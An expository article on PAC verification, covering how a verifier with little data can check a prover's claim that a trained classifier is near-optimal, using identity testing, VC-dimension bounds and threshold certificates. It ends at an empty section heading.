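# PAC verification: checking a learned model with less data than learning it takes

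## Background: learning from examples and testing a claimed distribution

PAC verification is a problem in the theory of machine learning. A prover has trained a model on plenty of data and claims that the model is close to the best of its kind. A verifier has little data and does not trust the prover. The two exchange messages, and the verifier looks at a few examples of its own, then either accepts a model or rejects. The problem is to determine how few examples the verifier needs, and whether that is fewer than it would need to train a model alone. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard definition of successful learning. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) introduced the problem in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*.

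### The buyer's problem

Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, gives the example of a seller who offers a model for $1,000,000 and reports 80% accuracy on a validation set (examples held back from training). The buyer must decide whether to accept the offer.

The buyer can check the 80% with little data by collecting fresh examples with known answers, running the model on them and counting the mistakes. The test set may be unrepresentative by chance, but Hoeffding's inequality limits that risk. The error rate observed on m independent examples differs from the true one by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2mt²). For t = 0.05 and a 5% chance of a larger gap, 738 examples are enough, whatever the model's size and however the seller trained it.

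The accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model is good. The model is excellent if the answers are so noisy that nothing could reach 81%, but on other tasks a little work would produce a model with 99% accuracy. The buyer needs a benchmark to compare the accuracy with, and that benchmark is unknown.

In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the seller first commits to a dataset by publishing a short string that fixes the data without revealing it. The seller then proves that a stated algorithm, run on that data, produces the model. In *ZKBoost* (2026), a protocol for the decision-tree method XGBoost, a valid proof guarantees only that whoever produced it knows *some* dataset from which the algorithm derives the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) defines soundness for large language models to mean that a trainer cannot swap in other weights, change the declared architecture, or claim a score on public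 data that the committed weights don't attain. Neither guarantee ties the training data to the population that the buyer cares about. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) exclude a provider who forges or freely chooses the dataset from their threat model, and observe that earlier work on proofs of training makes the same assumption.

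Goldwasser and colleagues had already pointed out two ways that a correctly executed training run can produce a bad model. The data may be skewed, through malice or carelessness, or the data may be fine but the training goes badly, as when a neural network gets stuck in a local minimum (a setting of the weights that no small change improves, although much better settings exist). Better cryptography would fix neither problem. In delegated computation, both parties know the input and only need to establish whether the prover computed the right result from it, but here the buyer has to judge the model against a population that the buyer can only sample.

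Proofs of training also take a long time to compute. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it is long, stateful and often randomized. Tan and colleagues estimate that a step-by-step proof of training the image-recognition network VGG-11 for 150 passes over the data would take 118,671 hours, more than thirteen years. Their alternative takes about 89 minutes, but it certifies only how stable the training loss stays under repeated small changes to the weights, which is a proxy for quality. They argue that nobody can certify performance on unseen data directly, because it depends on data nobody has. PAC verification avoids this problem by giving the verifier a little of that data.

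### What learning costs

The theory represents the population by a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x is a case and y is its correct label, 0 or 1. A labelled example is one random draw from D. A hypothesis is a rule that predicts y from x, and its loss is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example, so the seller's model has a loss of 0.2. The benchmark is Opt, the lowest loss of any rule in a hypothesis class H, which is a fixed set of rules that both parties know. A rule is ε-good if its loss is at most Opt + ε.

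The accuracy of one rule is not enough to determine Opt, as a small example shows. Let H be the class of intervals: for two numbers a ≤ b, the rule [a, b] labels every x from a to b as 1 and everything else as 0. Suppose that x is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each with probability 1/5, and that the correct labels are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The interval [1, 5] errs only at 3, so its loss is 0.2. No interval does better, since one that avoids 3 must miss at least two of the points labelled 1, so Opt is 0.2. Now suppose the correct labels are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 instead. The interval [1, 5] errs only at 5, so its loss is still 0.2, but [1, 4] never errs, so Opt is 0. A buyer who measures only the accuracy of [1, 5] gets 80% in both cases and cannot tell them apart.

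The second set of labels is a realizable case, meaning that some rule in the class has zero loss. If the buyer knows in advance that the task is realizable, verification is easy. The model is ε-good exactly when its loss is at most ε, and by Hoeffding's inequality a test set of order 1/ε² examples is enough to check this, up to a small margin. Verification becomes difficult in the agnostic case, which makes no assumption about Opt. This case matters most in practice because most real tasks have noisy labels or imperfect classes.

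With five points, the buyer could learn the labels directly. Learning a richer class takes more examples, and richness is usually measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to those points, some rule in the class produces exactly that assignment. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Intervals shatter {3, 7} because [0, 1] labels both points 0, [2, 4] labels only 3 as 1, [6, 8] labels only 7 as 1, and [2, 8] labels both 1. They shatter no set of three points, because no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one, so d = 2. If a rule may use up to k separate intervals, d rises to 2k, since the hardest pattern for 2k + 1 points alternates 1, 0, 1, …, 1 and needs k + 1 intervals.

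An agnostic PAC learner takes random examples from any distribution at all and, with probability at least 1 − δ, outputs an ε-good rule. The number of examples that this takes is of order

(d + log 1/δ) / ε².

Goldwasser and colleagues state this classical result and add that uniform convergence takes the same amount of data. Uniform convergence means that the error rate on the sample is close to the true loss for *every* rule in the class at once. It allows a learner to succeed by choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the sample. Suppose every sample error rate is within ε/2 of the true loss. Then the best rule in the class has a sample error rate of at most Opt + ε/2, and the chosen rule's is no higher. The chosen rule's true loss is at most ε/2 above its sample error rate, so it is at most Opt + ε, which makes the rule ε-good.

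Where does the d come from? Hoeffding's inequality makes the chance of a misleading sample exponentially small in mε² for a single rule. On a shattered set of d points the class produces 2^d different labellings, and the sample must mislead about none of them. Adding up 2^d small probabilities gives a small total only if mε² is at least of order d. (Infinite classes need a more careful count of labellings, but the answer comes out the same.)

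That argument shows that d/ε² examples suffice. To see that uniform convergence also needs that many, let D be uniform on a shattered set of d points and let every label be a fair coin toss. Every rule then has a true loss of exactly 1/2. But at each point the sample will, by chance, contain a few more of one label than of the other, and because the class shatters the set, it contains a rule that predicts the more frequent label at every point. With d = 1,000 and 100,000 examples, each point gets about 100 of them, and this rule errs on only about 46% of the sample. In general, the gap between the rule's true loss and its loss on the sample is of order √(d/m), so pushing it below ε takes order d/ε² examples. Learning also needs order d/ε² examples. If the coins are slightly biased, the learner has to find out which way most of them are biased, and each coin with a bias of ε takes about 1/ε²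 tosses.

Ignoring constants, for d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, measuring one rule's loss takes 100 examples and finding a near-optimal rule takes 100,000. The seller's claim amounts to saying that no rule in H beats the model by more than ε, so it concerns the whole class rather than just one rule.

### Interactive proofs

An idea from cryptography and complexity theory may help the buyer. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) builds its proof systems for learning on notions that date from 1985. In an interactive proof, a prover exchanges messages with a verifier to convince it that a statement is true. The prover may lie and may have unlimited computing power, but it cannot see the verifier's random choices. In a standard example, a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that the prover claims have different colours. The verifier hides the balls, tosses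 a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the prover can always answer correctly. Otherwise it can only guess, and its chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

Every such system must be complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement with high probability. Soundness means that a prover, whatever its strategy, has only a small probability of getting a false statement accepted. In PAC verification, the false statement is that a bad hypothesis is ε-good. The next section gives the exact guarantee.

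### Checking a description of the data

The prover could settle questions about every rule at once by sending the verifier a description of D itself. The verifier could then compute each rule's loss from the description, without any more data. This only helps if the verifier can check the description with less data than it would need to learn D.

Total variation distance, the usual measure of how wrong a description is, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For distributions p and q over N outcomes, it equals ½·Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are at distance 0.1. A rule's loss is the probability of the event that it mislabels an example, so a description within ε/2 of D gives every rule's loss to within ε/2. The best rule according to the description is then ε-good for D.

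This is more than the verifier needs, since only errors in the events that the class can express matter. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) studies identity testing restricted to such events, and proves that it is roughly equivalent to a simplified form of PAC verification in which the honest prover already has a description of the input distribution.

Learning a distribution over N outcomes to within ε takes order N/ε² samples. Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*, gives a proof that uses the same counting argument as uniform convergence. If the observed frequencies are more than ε away from the true distribution, some set of outcomes has an observed frequency that exceeds its true probability by more than ε. There are 2^N sets, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this for each one.

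An identity tester only checks whether a written description matches an unknown distribution, using samples from that distribution. It must accept if the two match exactly and reject if they are more than ε apart, in each case with probability at least 2/3, say. Either answer is allowed in between. This takes only on the order of √N/ε² samples. *A Survey on Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2020) presents the algorithms and Paninski's proof that no tester can do better in general.

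The square root comes from the birthday problem. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. A sample of size m has about m²/2 pairs, and if all N outcomes are equally likely, each pair matches with probability 1/N, so repeats start to appear when m is around √N. The uniform distribution produces the fewest repeats, since any unevenness makes some outcomes more likely to recur. With too few samples to produce repeats, a tester can miss even a large deviation from uniform. For example, a distribution that is uniform on a secret, randomly chosen half of the outcomes is far from uniform, at distance 1/2. Yet if N = 1,000,000, a sample of 100 from either distribution will almost certainly contain 100 different outcomes, so no algorithm can reliably tell the two apart.

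A tester can therefore check whether a distribution is uniform by counting the matching pairs in a sample. If the distribution is at distance ε or more from uniform, the probability that a pair matches is at least (1 + 4ε²)/N instead of 1/N. For N = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, a sample of size √N/ε² = 100,000 contains about five billion pairs. A uniform distribution gives about 5,000 matches, with a standard deviation of about 71, and a distribution that is 0.1 away gives at least 5,200 on average. A test that rejects uniformity when there are more than 5,100 matches will usually be right. With 10,000 samples, the averages are 50 and at least 52, and the standard deviation is about 7, so a gap of 2 is too small to detect reliably. Learning the distribution would take N/ε² = 100,000,000 samples, ignoring constants. The tester uses a thousandth of that, and about nine tenths of the outcomes never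 appear in its sample.

It took a while to prove that such a simple test is this good. The short analysis in Andoni and Shemla's lecture notes (2025), *Lecture 21*, has 1/ε⁴ in place of 1/ε², which would mean ten million samples in the example. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) bounds the variance more tightly and gets √N/ε². Its theorem has a constant of 3,200, so it formally requires 80 million samples here, but the arithmetic above suggests that most of that number comes from slack in the proof.

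Descriptions need not be uniform, but a trick attributed to Oded Goldreich reduces them to the uniform case, losing a constant factor. Suppose that the description gives three outcomes the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The trick splits the first outcome into two pieces and leaves the others whole, for four pieces in total. Whenever the first outcome comes up, the tester chooses one of its two pieces at random. If the description is right, all four pieces are equally likely. If it is wrong by ε, the distribution over pieces is at distance ε from uniform, and the tester will detect this from the collision count.

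An identity tester is guaranteed to accept a description only if it is exactly or very nearly right, but a prover who has learned D from examples will always be slightly off. A tester that accepted moderate errors would lose almost all of its advantage in sample size, because estimating the distance between two distributions, even roughly, takes nearly as many samples as there are outcomes, according to Canonne's survey. The tester that Goldwasser and colleagues use guarantees acceptance only for descriptions within ε³/(300·√N·log N) of the truth, which for N = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1 is less than one part in a billion. Counting collisions tolerates a larger error of about ε/(2√N), or 0.00005 for the same values. With either tester, the honest prover must know D far more precisely than ε, so it must collect more data than it would need just to learn a good hypothesis.

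## The definition of PAC verification

Goldwasser and colleagues' definition starts with a hypothesis class H, which the verifier and the prover both know, and a distribution D over labelled examples, which the verifier does not know. D belongs to an agreed family of distributions, and in the most demanding version that family contains every distribution. Both parties also receive the accuracy ε and the failure probability δ. Each has its own source of data about D and private coin tosses. In the simplest version, each party receives independent random examples from its source, m_V for the verifier and m_P for the honest prover.

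The two parties then take turns sending messages until the verifier stops and outputs either a rule h or "reject". The prover often begins by proposing a rule and spends the rest of the exchange defending it, but the verifier may also output a rule it has built itself with the prover's help.

L(h) denotes the loss of h. A verifier V and an honest prover P together PAC-verify H if the following two conditions hold for every ε and δ between 0 and 1 and every D in the family.

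Completeness requires that when V interacts with P, the probability that V outputs a rule h with L(h) ≤ Opt + ε is at least 1 − δ.

Soundness means that for every prover P′, the probability that V outputs a rule h with L(h) > Opt + ε after interacting with P′ is at most δ.

The probabilities are over the examples and the coin tosses. V is the same algorithm in both conditions because a buyer doesn't know in advance whether the seller is honest. The designer fixes V and its sample size without knowing D, and the dishonest prover P′ is chosen last. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2026) restates the definition for random examples and explicitly allows P′ to depend on D, ε and δ.

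A verifier can trivially satisfy soundness alone by always rejecting, or completeness alone by outputting whatever the prover proposes. It can satisfy both by ignoring the prover and learning from order d/ε² examples, so every class with finite VC dimension is formally PAC verifiable. The interesting question is how far below d/ε² the verifier's sample size can go.

Soundness means that a dishonest prover can get a bad model accepted with probability at most δ. It does not mean that an accepted model is ε-good with probability 1 − δ. Suppose that δ = 0.05 and that a hundred dishonest sellers each try to pass off a bad model. On average at most five will succeed, but every model that a buyer accepts from them is bad. The guarantee also covers only one exchange, so a seller who can keep trying will eventually succeed. The remedy is a smaller δ, which usually requires few extra samples because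 sample sizes tend to grow only with log(1/δ). A dishonest prover can also always cause a rejection, for instance by sending nonsense, so a rejection is a reason to doubt that the prover followed the protocol, but the model may still be excellent.

### What the two provers may know

The definition allows a dishonest prover unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of D. It allows complete knowledge because the buyer cannot limit what the seller knows, and the seller, who has the data, may have collected far more of it than the protocol calls for. Allowing unlimited computing power means that soundness depends only on statistics, with no assumption that some problem is too hard for the seller's computers.

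This leaves the verifier with only two secrets, its coin tosses and its own sample, and a badly designed protocol can reveal the sample. Suppose the buyer sends the seller 738 test questions before the seller commits to a model. A seller who knows the answers can reply with a model that gets those 738 right and everything else wrong. The model will score 100% on the test, but its true loss will be close to 1 if no single case is common.

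The honest prover faces much tighter limits. Goldwasser and colleagues require double efficiency, meaning that the running time and number of samples of both V and P must be polynomial in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and, where needed, parameters of the class such as d. Completeness guarantees what an honest prover can do, so it would be of little use if that prover needed abilities that nobody has.

In an earlier model, Chiesa and Gur (2018) studied interactive proofs about properties of distributions and gave the honest prover complete information about the distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that an approximate description would be enough, and that the prover could learn one from samples, but the number of samples would be proportional to the number of possible outcomes. If x consists of 100 yes-or-no features, there are more than 10³⁰ outcomes. A class over the same features may have a VC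 dimension of only a few hundred, so the honest prover would need far more samples than an ordinary learner.

Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto later dropped this requirement in the simplified definition they use in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, because they count only the verifier's samples. They suspect, but do not prove, that their concrete protocols have doubly efficient versions.

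### When some rule is nearly perfect

In the realizable case, where Opt = 0, the verifier only needs to test the proposed rule, which can take far less data than learning one. Suppose the verifier accepts if the rule errs on at most a 0.9ε fraction of the test examples. The measured error rate then has to be within 0.1ε of the true loss with probability 9/10. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 150/ε² examples are enough for this, or 15,000 for ε = 0.1.

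If the rule's loss is at most 0.8ε, the measured rate will then be at most 0.9ε with probability 9/10, and the verifier accepts. If the loss is above ε, the measured rate will be above 0.9ε with the same probability, and the verifier rejects. An honest prover therefore has to aim for a loss of at most 0.8ε to allow for error in the measured rate.

This calculation doesn't involve the VC dimension, d. Learning in the realizable case takes at least order d/ε examples, so with d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1 a learner needs around ten million, ignoring constants, while the verifier still needs 15,000. The ratio between the two grows without bound as d increases.

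The verifier needs even fewer examples if the prover trains a more accurate rule. Suppose the prover trains until its rule has a loss of at most 0.001, and the verifier accepts only if the rule makes no mistakes on 29 examples. A rule with a loss above 0.1 passes with probability below 0.9²⁹, which is less than 5%. The honest prover's rule fails with probability at most 29 × 0.001, or 2.9%. The verifier's sample falls from 15,000 to 29, but the prover has to reach a loss a hundred times lower than the buyer requires.

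Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the unbounded gap remains under the weaker assumption that Opt ≤ ε/2. Soundness doesn't need any assumption about Opt, because Opt can't be negative and so a rule with a loss of at most ε is always ε-good. Only completeness needs the assumption. For example, if the best rule in the class has a loss of 0.15 and ε = 0.1, the verifier will reject every honest prover. A buyer who wrongly assumes that the task is realizable may get no model, but is still protected from a bad one.

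### When Opt is unknown

Mutreja and Shafer describe the assumptions behind unbounded gaps as strong, and most of the theory doesn't rely on them. In the agnostic case, the verifier has to compare the measured loss with Opt + ε instead of ε.

A prover can show that Opt is *low* by giving the verifier one good rule to test. Showing that Opt is *high* is harder because it means ruling out every better rule in the class. A dishonest seller can exploit this difficulty by keeping a rule with a loss of 0.05, offering one with a loss of 0.15, and claiming that 0.15 is the best anyone can do. The buyer's test will confirm only that the offered rule has a loss of 0.15. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the task of showing that Opt is high to the complexity class coNP, where the prover must show that no solution exists.

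Can the buyer estimate Opt without help, by finding the rule in H that best fits a small sample? Suppose H shatters a set of a million points, and x is uniform on that set. If each point's label was fixed by a single coin toss, some rule in H matches all the labels, so Opt = 0. If the label is instead a new coin toss every time the point comes up, every rule has a loss of 1/2, so Opt = 1/2.

A buyer with 100 examples has a 99.5% chance of seeing 100 different points with random-looking labels, and then cannot tell the two worlds apart. In both, some rule in the class fits the sample perfectly. A seller in the first world can offer a rule that is right half the time, claim that the labels are pure noise, and pass any test the buyer can run on those examples. To sell honestly in the second world, the seller must send something that the buyer can check and that a seller in the first world could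 not fake, such as a description of D that the buyer checks with an identity tester.

Researchers had already studied how to judge Opt from samples without a prover. In property testing for learning, which Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron introduced in 1998, an algorithm must decide whether Opt is 0 or at least ε. This can be hard because the algorithm has no candidate rule to test. PAC verification with Opt = 0 is easy because the prover does the difficult part by supplying a rule. In the agnostic case the verifier must also bound Opt from below, which is harder, but it can demand evidence from the prover. Goldwasser and colleagues note that "Opt is at least ℓ" is a property of the distribution D, so a proof of it is a special case of the proofs that Chiesa and Gur studied.

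### Variants of the definition

Several details of the definition change what a theorem about it is worth.

The first protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues guarantees only a loss of at most α·Opt + ε, with α = 2. They call the general version α-PAC verification, and the definition above is the case α = 1. The factor of 2 matters little when Opt is small. With Opt = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the buyer gets a loss of at most 0.03 instead of 0.02. With Opt = 0.2 and the same ε, the bound is 0.41, which is not much better than guessing. Once Opt reaches 1/4, the guarantee is trivial, because one of the two constant rules, "always 0" and "always 1", has a loss of at most 1/2 on any distribution.

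A *proper* verifier never outputs a rule outside H, whatever the prover does, while an *improper* one may. In both cases, the output rule must do nearly as well as the best rule in H. A buyer who needs a rule of a particular form, such as a short decision tree that a doctor can read, needs a proper verifier. The distinction also matters for impossibility results, because a proof that every proper verifier needs many samples doesn't rule out an improper one that needs fewer.

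The two parties may also have different kinds of data. A random example is like a patient record that happens to be in the files. A membership query is more like a laboratory experiment, because the learner picks a point x and asks for its label. Queries can make learning much easier, but they tend to be expensive. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also asked whether a verifier with only random examples can check a result that the prover could find only with queries.

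Queries of this kind require each x to have one correct label, y = f(x) for some function f. In the general definition, the label may be random even when x is known, as when two patients with identical records have different outcomes. Even with a fixed f, the task may not be realizable, because f may lie outside H. For example, no interval produces the labels 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Protocols that rely on a fixed f are therefore agnostic about the class, but they exclude noisy labels.

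Protocols also differ in the number of messages. If the prover sends a single message and the verifier never replies, the message works like a certificate that the prover could publish for anyone with a few examples to check. With more rounds, the verifier can ask questions that the prover couldn't foresee. The test with the colour-blind verifier and two balls depends on this, since a prover who had to write down all its answers before the coin tosses would do no better than chance.

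The definition assumes that both parties draw their data from the same D. Goldwasser and colleagues leave other cases to future work, such as a prover whose labels contain fewer errors than the verifier's. Soundness holds against every prover, including one that learned from the wrong population, so the verifier remains protected. Completeness is not guaranteed in that case, and an honest prover may be unable to convince the verifier.

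### Assumptions about the inputs

A protocol may need to assume something about how the inputs x are distributed, for instance that they are uniform. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* makes room for such assumptions by using two families of distributions, one for completeness and one for soundness. (The definition there also requires a proper verifier.) It distinguishes three settings:

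| Setting | Completeness holds for | Soundness holds for |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution-free | every D | every D |
| Distribution-specific | every D whose inputs follow a fixed distribution | the same D |
| Testable | every D whose inputs follow a fixed distribution | every D |

In all three versions, the labels are arbitrary. The distribution-specific version is the riskiest for a buyer because, if the protocol assumes uniform inputs and the real ones are not uniform, the guarantee no longer holds and the buyer may accept a bad model without warning. In the testable version, a wrong assumption can only cause the verifier to reject an honest prover. The same is true of the 0.9ε test, where the assumption is about Opt instead of the inputs.

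The testable setting comes from work on learning without a prover, where an algorithm may decline to output a rule if its sample looks unlike the inputs it was designed for. It lies between the other two settings in difficulty, because any distribution-free protocol is also testable for every input distribution, and any testable protocol is also distribution-specific for its own input distribution.

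### Buying trained models

Goldwasser and colleagues proposed two uses. The first is the buyer's problem, in which a client hires a company to train a custom model. Mutreja and Shafer call this service "data collection with ML training."

The founders of PAC verification say it is useful only where checking a model takes substantially fewer resources than learning it. In 2020 they listed protocols for learning problems common in practice as future work.

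Completeness is a further obstacle because it requires an honest company to find a rule within ε of the best in the class. Mutreja and Shafer point out that many popular algorithms don't achieve this, or at least nobody can prove that they do. A company that trains a neural network in good faith may not know whether other weights would be much better. Mutreja and Shafer therefore also define a version in which the model must match the expected performance of a named algorithm instead of Opt.

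### Cheaper replication of scientific studies

The second proposal concerns science, where many published findings fail to replicate. A laboratory that wants to check a result normally repeats the whole study, but a verifier might need less new data. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address the incentives of researchers and journals, poor statistical training, or the failure to publish full data and procedures. They argue only that it could make replication cheaper for some kinds of study, and that even a modest saving would be worthwhile.

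They also raise an objection to their own idea. Studies typically find that one particular hypothesis has a certain accuracy, for example that smoking predicts lung cancer. Checking that takes order 1/ε² examples and no prover. PAC verification helps only if the study claims that no other hypothesis in some class does better. They answer with four kinds of study that make such a claim, or one close to it.

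Suppose researchers find that accordion players get a certain cancer more often. Accordion players may be older, so the researchers control for age and other confounding variables. Their conclusion is then roughly that the best prediction rule gives weight to accordion playing even when the class includes rules based on age. If many possible confounders interact, the class of rival explanations can be large, and a verifier could save a lot of data. In regression analysis, researchers similarly report the best-fitting formula within a class such as the linear functions.

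The other two kinds come from genetics. A study might list the 100 genetic variants most strongly associated with a disease. Goldwasser and colleagues write this as an optimization over all lists of 100, and concede that it resembles PAC verification but isn't strictly an instance of it. Another study might report that no variant on a certain chromosome is associated with the disease. For this case, they build a class that contains the two constant rules and, for each variant, a rule that predicts the disease in everyone who carries that variant. The verifier then checks that a constant rule is ε-good.

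The case of negative results is weaker than it looks, although they say it falls squarely within the framework. Suppose that 1% of people have the disease and that a variant doubles the risk to 2%. "Always healthy" predicts better than the rule based on the variant, because 98% of carriers are healthy. So the constant rule can be the best in the class even when the association is real. Drawing equal numbers of patients and healthy people would fix this, since any variant that is more common among patients then predicts better than a constant.

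The possible saving in data is also small. A finite class of N rules has a VC dimension of at most log₂ N, so for 100,000 variants d is at most 16. Ignoring constants, learning the best rule would take only about 16 times as much data as testing a single rule, and no verifier could save more than that factor. The case for replicating studies with less data is stronger when they have many interacting confounders, because d can be much larger.

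## Certificates that every rule in a class must err: thresholds

When the verifier knows nothing about Opt, an honest prover has to show that no rule in the class does much better than the one it offers. The first protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues does this with a *certificate of loss*, which lets the verifier check that every rule in the class has at least a stated loss. The prover sends a single message containing a rule h, a certificate, and the loss ℓ that the certificate should establish. The verifier uses examples to estimate the loss of h and to check the certificate, and rejects if the certificate fails or if the loss of h is too far above ℓ. The form of the certificate depends on the class, and theirs is for thresholds.

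### One threshold

An increasing threshold labels a number x between 0 and 1 as 0 if x is below some cut-off t, and as 1 otherwise. For example, a spam filter might block every email with a spam score of at least t. The certificate consists of two points, a ≤ b. Let A be the event that an example has x < a and label 1, and let B be the event that it has x ≥ b and label 0. If A and B both have probability ℓ, then every threshold has a loss of at least ℓ.

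To see why, take any cut-off t. If t is below a, the rule labels everything from a upwards as 1, so it mislabels every example in B. If t is at a or above, the rule labels everything below a as 0, so it mislabels every example in A. Its loss is at least ℓ in both cases.

For example, suppose x is uniform and the correct labels are 0 up to 0.3, then 1 up to 0.5, then 0 up to 0.6, and 1 from there on. The cut-off 0.3 errs only between 0.5 and 0.6, so its loss is 0.1. The seller offers this rule with the certificate a = 0.4, b = 0.5. The 1-labels to the left of 0.4 lie between 0.3 and 0.4, and the 0-labels to the right of 0.5 lie between 0.5 and 0.6, so each set has probability 0.1. So no threshold has a loss below 0.1, and the seller's rule is the best in the class.

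The buyer only has to estimate the probabilities of A and B. By Hoeffding's inequality, 5,478 examples are enough to estimate both to within 0.02 with at least 95% probability. If A and B each make up 10% of the sample and the estimates are that accurate, both true probabilities are at least 0.08, so every threshold has a loss of at least 0.08.

This doesn't save any data yet. A single threshold has VC dimension 1, so learning it also takes order 1/ε² examples.

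### Where the factor of 2 comes from

In that example the certificate establishes the exact value of Opt, but this isn't always possible. Suppose instead that the correct labels follow the cut-off 0.5, except for a random 20% of emails, which have the opposite label. The best threshold is then 0.5, with a loss of 0.2. Half of its errors are 1-labels on the left and half are 0-labels on the right, so the certificate a = b = 0.5 only proves that every threshold has a loss of at least 0.1. No other certificate does better. If a is at most 0.5, A has a probability of at most 0.1. If a is greater than 0.5, so is b, and B has a probability below 0.1.

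A certificate for half of Opt always exists. Let t be the best cut-off. Its errors are 1-labels to the left of t, with total probability p, and 0-labels to the right, with total probability q, so p + q = Opt. If p and q are equal, a = b = t works. Otherwise, suppose p is larger. Move a left from t until the 1-labels to the left of a have probability exactly Opt/2. The 1-labels between a and t then have probability p − Opt/2. Changing the cut-off from t to a would correct the errors on those 1-labels but create errors on the 0-labels between a and t. Since t is the best cut-off, those 0-labels must have probability at least p − Opt/2, which equals Opt/2 − q. The 0-labels to the right of t have probability q, so b can move left from t, without passing a, until the 0-labels to its right have probability Opt/2.

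The argument assumes that no single value of x has positive probability, because otherwise a could jump past the desired total. For discrete data, such as ages in whole years, Goldwasser and colleagues let the certificate count only a stated fraction of the examples at the boundary point.

An honest prover can find a certificate from samples. It draws enough examples that, for every interval and either label, the observed frequency is close to the true probability. It sets ℓ to half the lowest error rate of any cut-off on the sample, plus a small margin so that ℓ doesn't fall below Opt/2. Then it searches all pairs of sample points for the a and b that bring the observed frequencies of A and B closest to ℓ. For a total error of η, the prover needs on the order of (1/η²)·log(1/η) examples when the failure probability is fixed.

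Because an honest prover may only be able to certify half of Opt, the verifier has to accept rules with a loss of up to about 2ℓ. In the protocol, the verifier's tests ensure, except with small probability, that L(h) ≤ 2ℓ + ε/2 and that Opt ≥ ℓ − ε/4. Together these give

L(h) ≤ 2·(Opt + ε/4) + ε/2 = 2·Opt + ε.

A dishonest seller can exploit this slack. In the first example, the cut-off 0.6 has a loss of 0.2, twice that of the best rule. The seller can offer this cut-off with the same certificate for 0.1, and the buyer will accept it, because the certificate doesn't show whether Opt is 0.1 or 0.2. An honest prover supplies a rule with a loss of at most Opt + ε/6, so the factor of 2 doesn't affect a buyer who deals with an honest prover.

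### Many thresholds at once

The saving in data appears when each rule combines many thresholds. Goldwasser and colleagues divide the line from 0 to d into d intervals of length 1, and a rule in the class 𝒯_d has a separate cut-off in each interval. For example, a spam filter could have a personal cut-off for each of d users. A point x between i − 1 and i would then stand for an email to user i, with its position in the interval giving the spam score. The VC dimension of 𝒯_d is d, because one point from each interval makes a shattered set, but no rule in the class can label two points in the same interval 1 on the left and 0 on the right.

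A certificate for 𝒯_d is a list of d certificates, one per interval, with losses ℓ₁, …, ℓ_d that add up to ℓ. Whatever cut-off a rule uses in interval i, its errors there have a probability of at least ℓᵢ, so its total loss is at least ℓ. The factor of 2 stays the same because each interval's certificate reaches at least half the best possible loss in that interval.

The verifier now has 2d probabilities to check, those of A₁, B₁, …, A_d, B_d. Estimating them all takes order d/ε² examples, as many as learning. Checking only the totals takes few examples, but a dishonest prover can pass that check. Suppose a million users receive equally many emails, with uniform scores. Half of them want every email blocked, and the other half want none blocked. Some rule in the class is then always right, so Opt = 0. But a dishonest seller claims that the labels are coin tosses, in which case Opt would be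 1/2, and sends the certificate aᵢ = bᵢ = the middle of the interval, with each ℓᵢ equal to a quarter of a millionth. If the labels really were coin tosses, the Aᵢ would have total probability 1/4, and so would the Bᵢ. The totals are the same in the real data, where all the probability of the Aᵢ comes from the users who want everything blocked and all the probability of the Bᵢ comes from the other users.

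The verifier therefore uses an identity tester to compare the whole list with the data at once. It sorts each example into one of 2d + 1 regions: A₁, B₁, …, A_d, B_d, or "everything else". According to the certificate, Aᵢ and Bᵢ each have probability ℓᵢ, and the last region has probability 1 − 2ℓ. If the true distribution over regions is within total variation distance λ of this description, the errors in the listed probabilities add up to at most 2λ, so Opt is at least ℓ − 2λ.

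In the spam example, the buyer can detect the false certificate by counting matching pairs. If the certificate were correct, two million regions would each have a probability of 0.00000025. Instead, one million of them have twice that probability and the other million are empty, which doubles the chance that two examples fall into the same region. A sample of 30,000 emails has about 450 million pairs. Outside the "everything else" region, about 56 of these pairs would match if the certificate were correct, with a standard deviation of about 8, compared with about 112 when it is false. The buyer can thus reject the certificate even though at most 3% of users appear in the sample. Learning a million cut-offs would take at least on the order of a million examples.

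Goldwasser and colleagues prove less favourable bounds. Their verifier uses order √d·log d·log(1/δ)/ε⁶ examples. For ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁶ is a million, whereas the corresponding factor for learning, 1/ε², is only a hundred. Ignoring constants, the proved bound is lower than the number of examples needed for learning only when there are more than ten billion thresholds. The factor 1/ε⁶ comes from the old identity tester they use, and they expected a better one to replace it with 1/ε².

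The honest prover also needs many examples, about d³ up to logarithmic factors, because the identity tester tolerates only a total error of order 1/√d in the certificate. Dividing that error equally among d intervals leaves each with an error of order 1/d^1.5, and measuring a frequency that precisely takes about d³ examples. For a thousand thresholds, that is a billion examples, ignoring constants and the dependence on ε, while learning needs only on the order of d. The arrangement therefore makes sense only if data is far cheaper for the seller than for the buyer.

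### Two objections to the saving

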